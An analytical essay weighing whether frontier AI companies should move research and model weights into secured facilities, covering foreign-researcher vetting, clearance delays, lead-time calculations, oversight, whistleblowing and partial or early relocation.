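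A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights of a top-priority model, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent. This estimate is one unnamed person's guess, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from moving research to secured facilities. A government project would also have tools that don't depend on location, such as intrusive vetting and prison sentences for leakers.

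The risk that a foreign service recruits an employee to steal a secret may depend more on how many people know the secret than on where they work. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of working for a foreign service. If 1,000 people know a method, the chance that at least one is a spy is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent. If only 50 people know it, the chance is about 5 per cent, though a foreign service would presumably try harder to recruit one of the 50. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. A company could therefore reduce this risk a lot by restricting access in its existing building.

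### Foreign researchers

The best public figures suggest that a ban on foreign-born researchers would cripple the US companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A survey by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including one in 2024, had done their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. The companies do not publish their own figures, but a senior researcher at one told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at the frontier companies were born abroad, and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals.

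These figures do not show how many people would lose their jobs in a move, because they do not include citizenship. A researcher born in Shanghai who is now a US citizen can apply for a security clearance. Researchers with green cards (permanent residence) or work visas normally cannot get one, although export controls treat green card holders as "US persons" and visa holders as foreign persons.

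In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed a rule of this kind on Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a 12 June letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone outside the country or to any foreign person inside it. An official said another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

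Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the evidence the company had seen involved only minor flaws. Anthropic could not screen its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

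The letter was about misuse, not theft, and did not require anyone to move. But it shows how quickly a company could lose the work of its foreign staff, although there is no public estimate of how much work Anthropic lost. The letter also caused confusion about who was covered. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* describes rumours that the researcher Andrej Karpathy could not use Anthropic's models, although his green card made him exempt. Just Security relays a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

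Rules against foreign researchers address a real security concern. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China pressures researchers through relatives in China, for example by limiting the relatives' health care or careers, and in serious cases by imprisoning them. They said this also happens to some US citizens of Chinese origin. But nationality is a poor way to identify spies. Of the three best-documented spies at Los Alamos, a rule against foreigners would have excluded only Fuchs, because Hall and Greenglass were both born in New York.

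Just Security recommends vetting people according to how much harm they could do. Most employees would undergo basic checks of their immigration status and be screened against official lists. Staff who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would answer questions about travel, finances and foreign contacts. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks. US defence export rules already take a similar approach, in which nationality alone does not always disqualify someone.

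This seems a better approach than exclusion, but Chinese nationals would still be kept out of some work. Some jobs would require an individual export licence, and the employee could not do the controlled work while waiting for it. US policy is to refuse such licences for Chinese nationals when the work involves technical data about weapons. A government-run site that required clearances would probably exclude them from most of its work. Harris and Harris suggest expanding Limited Access Authorization, which helps national laboratories hire foreigners.

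### Waiting for clearances and working more slowly

Most staff would have to wait months for a clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports an average of 243 days for a top secret clearance, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision. An official report, *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*, gives 205 days for top secret and 92 for secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. The official figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, so they are not directly comparable with those from ClearanceJobs.

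AI may speed up security clearances. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is using AI to make small decisions that a person then reviews. But the investigation accounts for only 97 of the 243 days an average top secret clearance takes, so eliminating it without shortening the other steps would still leave 146 days. Harris and Harris prefer private background checks, which they consider faster and more thorough, because the official process makes little use of foreign-language sources or commercial data.

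Private checks have legal problems in California, where most frontier companies are based. Candidates there have the right to request copies of certain reports that an employer orders from an outside investigator. An employer would not want to hand over a report on a candidate's possible ties to a foreign intelligence service. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists help with vetting among the ways security agencies may assist AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation about access.

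Companies can start vetting staff before a move, while work continues as usual. Persuading staff to move may be harder. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that if you tell top engineers to live in rural North Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". Harris and Harris acknowledge that some would refuse, but suspect that many of the best would accept close surveillance and a remote site because they see their work as a calling.

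Neither side has survey evidence on how many researchers would refuse to work in a secured facility. Talented people accepted isolation at Los Alamos, but they did so during a world war, and no startup was offering them millions of dollars to work elsewhere. A high rate of refusal would also reduce security, because people who leave take their knowledge of the company's methods with them.

Nobody has measured how much a secured facility would slow AI research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow both safety research and work on more capable models. Harris and Harris want the private sector to develop tools that make secure work more convenient, possibly with government subsidies. A trial with a few teams would provide much better evidence than exists now.

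### How long a lead lasts

In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Mahmood estimated that Chinese frontier AI was about seven months behind American AI. A top secret clearance takes 243 days on average, which is longer than this lead.

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States is better off researching at 90 per cent of its current speed and keeping the results than researching at full speed while China steals everything. That is true, but it compares perfect protection with total theft, and the United States is probably choosing between two levels of partial protection.

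Suppose the lead is seven months and would stay there if nothing changed. A fraction *s* of lost speed costs 12*s* months of lead over a year. Suppose also that a theft would erase the whole lead, and that moving cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 50 to 10 per cent. The expected lead after a year is then:

- without the move: 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 months;
- with the move: (7 − 12*s*) × 0.9 months.

At a 10 per cent slowdown, the move leaves an expected lead of 5.2 months and is clearly worthwhile. At a 50 per cent slowdown, it leaves only 0.9 months. The two options leave the same expected lead at a slowdown of about 26 per cent. The probabilities in this example are invented, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which nobody has measured.

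Stealing methods probably would not erase the whole lead, either. Harris and Harris advise assuming that China already knows all the US companies' algorithmic secrets. If it does, Chinese companies are about seven months behind even with those secrets, so something else must be holding them back, probably a shortage of chips. If China knows much less, better protection might preserve more of the lead, but the current situation is also less dire than Harris and Harris suggest. In either case, a country with more chips can keep some advantage after a theft, because it can run more copies of the same model or run each copy for longer.

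Other countries can also get good ideas without spying. According to Harris and Harris, the Chinese company DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques that together made training more than ten times as efficient. According to VandeHei, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. If two US companies can make the same discovery at about the same time, a Chinese company might make it some months later without stealing anything.

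Distillation shortens the lead further. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI say China-based companies distill frontier US models. Moving research to a secured facility helps against this only for models that the company does not release.

Isolation would therefore protect a lead best when a model is unreleased. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research, shortly before it starts to make very fast progress. A rival could use the stolen copy to begin the same process at once. A lead of seven months could be extremely valuable at that point, and the company would have little reason to let outsiders query the model. For an ordinary chatbot that goes on sale a few weeks after training, the same protection would probably not be worthwhile.

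### Power, safety research and dissent

Harris and Harris support a national project, but besides theft, they worry that whoever controls a very powerful AI could escape the normal limits on political power. Security increases this risk, because protecting the project means keeping the group in charge small. They recommend independent approvals for major decisions and a way to halt development, using the nuclear weapons chain of command as a model. They want these checks in place before anyone needs them, because people who already control such a system may not agree to new limits.

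The risk is smaller if a company runs its own secured site under outside inspection than if one government project replaces several competing companies. Most specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris thought the government should supervise a national project but not run it day to day.

Government can also gain influence in secret without moving researchers. VandeHei reports that the NSA checks unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government and companies handled the encryption problem. So keeping research in ordinary offices does not guarantee openness, but moving it to a secured facility would make such decisions harder for outsiders to discover.

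Relocation would make whistleblowing harder. Much of the evidence for moving comes from current and former employees who talked to Aschenbrenner or to Harris and Harris about weak security. If their work had been classified, some of those conversations might have been crimes. An employee at a classified site can usually take concerns to an inspector general or to certain members of Congress, but not to a newspaper. Harris and Harris propose explicit protections, a duty to report problems, and overseers who talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers. Their sources say companies have sometimes used policy staff to filter what officials hear, so direct contact would be useful whether or not the research moves.

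Outside safety researchers would also lose access unless the facility arranged to admit them. A reviewer might wait months for approval and then need a security officer to clear the results before publication. METR already had to leave out most of its best evidence about Anthropic, even though Anthropic's offices are not classified. Outside researchers could instead study openly available models, which are often only months behind. But they would miss problems that appear first in the most capable models, which the company would keep in the facility.

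Rival states would probably notice a large secured site. Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked agreed a national project's electricity use would reveal it. They expect that China would respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American project, perhaps by quietly delaying deliveries of transformers and other parts. But they think China is already pushing hard, so the extra provocation may be limited.

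A single site also gives an attacker a single target. If sabotage disabled it, its researchers might have to continue in less secure buildings, where their work would be easier to steal. Harris and Harris do not think that even an extremely secure site would be enough, and want their proposed national project to run operations against China's AI programme from the start. This would greatly increase the risk of escalation, which is a reason to be cautious about their project but not an objection to a company moving a few of its own teams into a more secure facility.

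### How China restricts its researchers

China seems to have chosen a cheaper way to keep people and secrets at home. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as trade or state secrets. Local governments reportedly called headhunters who tried to recruit DeepSeek's staff and told them to stop. The Communist Party committee of Zhejiang province, where the company is based, reportedly screened potential investors. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States.

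These measures make it harder for foreign companies to hire researchers and for foreign spies to approach them abroad. They do nothing against hackers or spies inside China. They also did not require DeepSeek to stop publishing, so the company kept some of its staff in the country while releasing methods and models that anyone could use.

The United States could not easily copy this. Confiscating the passports of private employees would face serious legal challenges, and many foreign researchers would leave before the rule took effect. Some would probably go to China, which Just Security describes as the main alternative destination. Milder rules, such as requiring staff to give notice of trips or carry an empty laptop when travelling, are easier to defend. They would protect the company at much lower cost than moving its whole staff to a remote secured facility.

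### Moving only some of the work

Most of the objections are weaker if a company moves less into a secured facility. Moving only the weights of unreleased models would affect perhaps dozens of employees, since few people need to read them directly, as Nevo told AI Frontiers. It would also protect the asset for which isolation works best.

A company could also protect its most valuable method by moving the small group of people who know how to implement it to a secure office in the same city. That would be less secure than a remote campus, because spies can watch and approach people more easily in a city. But fewer people would quit, and the company would avoid most of the delay.

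Another option is to move work only when it involves a model that passes a stated capability threshold, such as being able to automate most AI research or reliably find serious flaws in widely used software. This limits the burden to the projects where a theft would do the most harm. But a company often discovers what a model can do only after training it, when copies may already exist in several places. The company also has a commercial reason to conclude that its model is just below the threshold.

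A threshold should therefore depend on forecasts and early tests as well as on the finished model, and an outside body should check the decision. If a model turns out to be more capable than expected, the company could use one of Nevo's proposed pilot sites, or perhaps rent space in a SCIF-accredited data centre like those Constantin described.

The encryption discoveries show that thresholds should apply to results as well as models. A model might be safe to use in an ordinary office for years and then produce one proof that a foreign intelligence service would want. Staff would need a way to move that result to an isolated computer within hours, limit who could see it and tell the government. A rule based only on the model's average test scores would not cover such a result.

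### Building before the need is certain

Secure facilities take years to build, so a company that waits until it needs one may have to choose between stopping work and continuing with poor security. Aschenbrenner also thinks gradual improvements would disrupt research less than a sudden government crackdown. Harris and Harris go further, saying nobody can retrofit a data centre to withstand China. In April 2025 they thought the United States might have to start building a secure site within months.

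That advice depended on very fast progress, which they acknowledged was uncertain. But building early can make sense even if the need may never arise. Let *p* be the chance that the company will need the site, *C* the cost of its extra security, and *L* the harm from a theft. Let *r* be the amount by which the site would reduce the chance of a theft during the years when a late builder would still be waiting. If the need arises, the company pays *C* whether it builds early or late. Building early wastes money only if the need never arises, so it is worthwhile when:

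*p* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose the extra security costs $5 billion, there is a 30 per cent chance it will be needed, and, if it is needed, having it ready would cut the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. Building early then pays if a theft would do more than about $58 billion of harm (0.7 × 5 ÷ 0.06). Most companies would lose less than that themselves, but the harm to the public could easily be larger if the stolen model were very dangerous. The calculation is therefore mainly an argument for government support.

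The think tank IFP (2025) proposed that the government use its powers under the Defense Production Act to speed up permits for data centres while requiring better security. Companies badly want faster permits, and in return they would build in walls and shielding that are hard to add later. The security requirement would also be easier to enforce than a promise to improve an existing site, because the government could inspect the building before it opened.

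If the company builds early, it might build the wrong thing, because the SL5 standard is still a draft and suitable chips do not exist yet. It would therefore be sensible to start with the parts that are unlikely to change, such as land with space around it, thick walls, room for shielding and separate power supplies. Researchers could keep working in their current offices until a project needed the site. By then, pilots like those that Nevo and the SL5 Task Force plan might have shown which rules researchers could work with.
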